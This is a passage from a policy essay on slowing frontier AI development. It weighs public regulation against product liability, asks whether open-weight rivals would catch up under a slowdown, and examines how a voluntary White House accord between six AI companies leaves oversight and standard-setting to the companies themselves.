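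If the pace has to slow, a public rule is better than a private agreement, because courts can review it and customers can object to it. Amodei also prefers a public rule, and The American Conservative quotes him as saying that the most effective method is regulation covering all the leading US companies. But a regulator could also set a pace that suits the leading companies, so the safeguards on evidence and expiry would matter here too.

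### Could lawsuits replace a regulator?

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets victims sue the company whose product harmed them. Under that approach, no agency decides what developers can release, so developers have less to capture. In Townhall, Erick Erickson adds that an audit costs a startup as much as it costs Anthropic, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. He found it suspicious that Amodei's September essay didn't mention liability.

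Amodei (2026) answered that complaint in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. thezvi quotes him as saying that obeying such a law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits and that states should mostly be free to go further. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

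Liability is also a weaker deterrent for small firms than Erickson suggests. If a model caused $1 billion in damage, Anthropic could pay with about 1.5% of its annual revenue, while a startup with sales of $10 million would go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid. Victims would struggle to collect anything from a developer in China. Lawsuits also come after the harm, when nobody can recall the released weights.

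Courts could harm competition by holding open developers responsible for whatever strangers do with their models, which could stop American releases as effectively as a ban. Europe will provide some evidence, since the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they may exempt a volunteer's model but not a company's.

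### Would open-weight competitors catch up?

A common reply to the cartel charge is that slowing only the leaders would help everyone else. For example, if open-weight models are 4 months behind, closed developers drop to half their normal speed, and open developers carry on as before, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after eight months.

This would be a strange way for Anthropic to protect its market, and it could also be bad for safety. Suppose closed models would have reached a certain hacking ability in month 6 and open models in month 10. If the slowdown delays only the closed models, to month 12, attackers still get the ability from open models in month 10, but defenders lose their 4 months' notice. Slowing the leaders gives them more time to make their own models safe, but it can take away the time for defenders that the time-window argument is supposed to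 preserve.

The example assumes that open developers don't depend on the leaders. If they mostly copied closed models, they would slow down too, the 4-month lag would remain, and everyone would get more time. The truth is probably in between, since Chinese developers distill closed models but also make their own advances.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would combine the slowdown with restrictions on chips for China and measures against unauthorised distillation, to stop rivals from catching up while the leaders slow down. The slowdown alone doesn't look like capture, but the whole package might protect Anthropic quite well from competition.

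A law could loosen the speed limit automatically whenever open models came within, say, two months of the leaders. This would stop the leaders from being overtaken, but it would let the least careful developer set the pace for everyone. It would also give officials who favoured a slowdown another reason to hold back open competitors.

### What the White House accord leaves to the companies

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks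 the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

The accord barely restricts open weights, and two of its signatories, Meta and Nvidia, profit from open models. The accord is more vulnerable to corrosive capture, because it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

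The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Congress may later copy those standards into law, and six large companies would then have written the rules for everyone else. The government could reduce that risk by publishing the drafts and inviting small developers, academics and customers to the meetings. More participants would make agreement slower, and some would push for weaker standards because they couldn't afford to meet strict ones.
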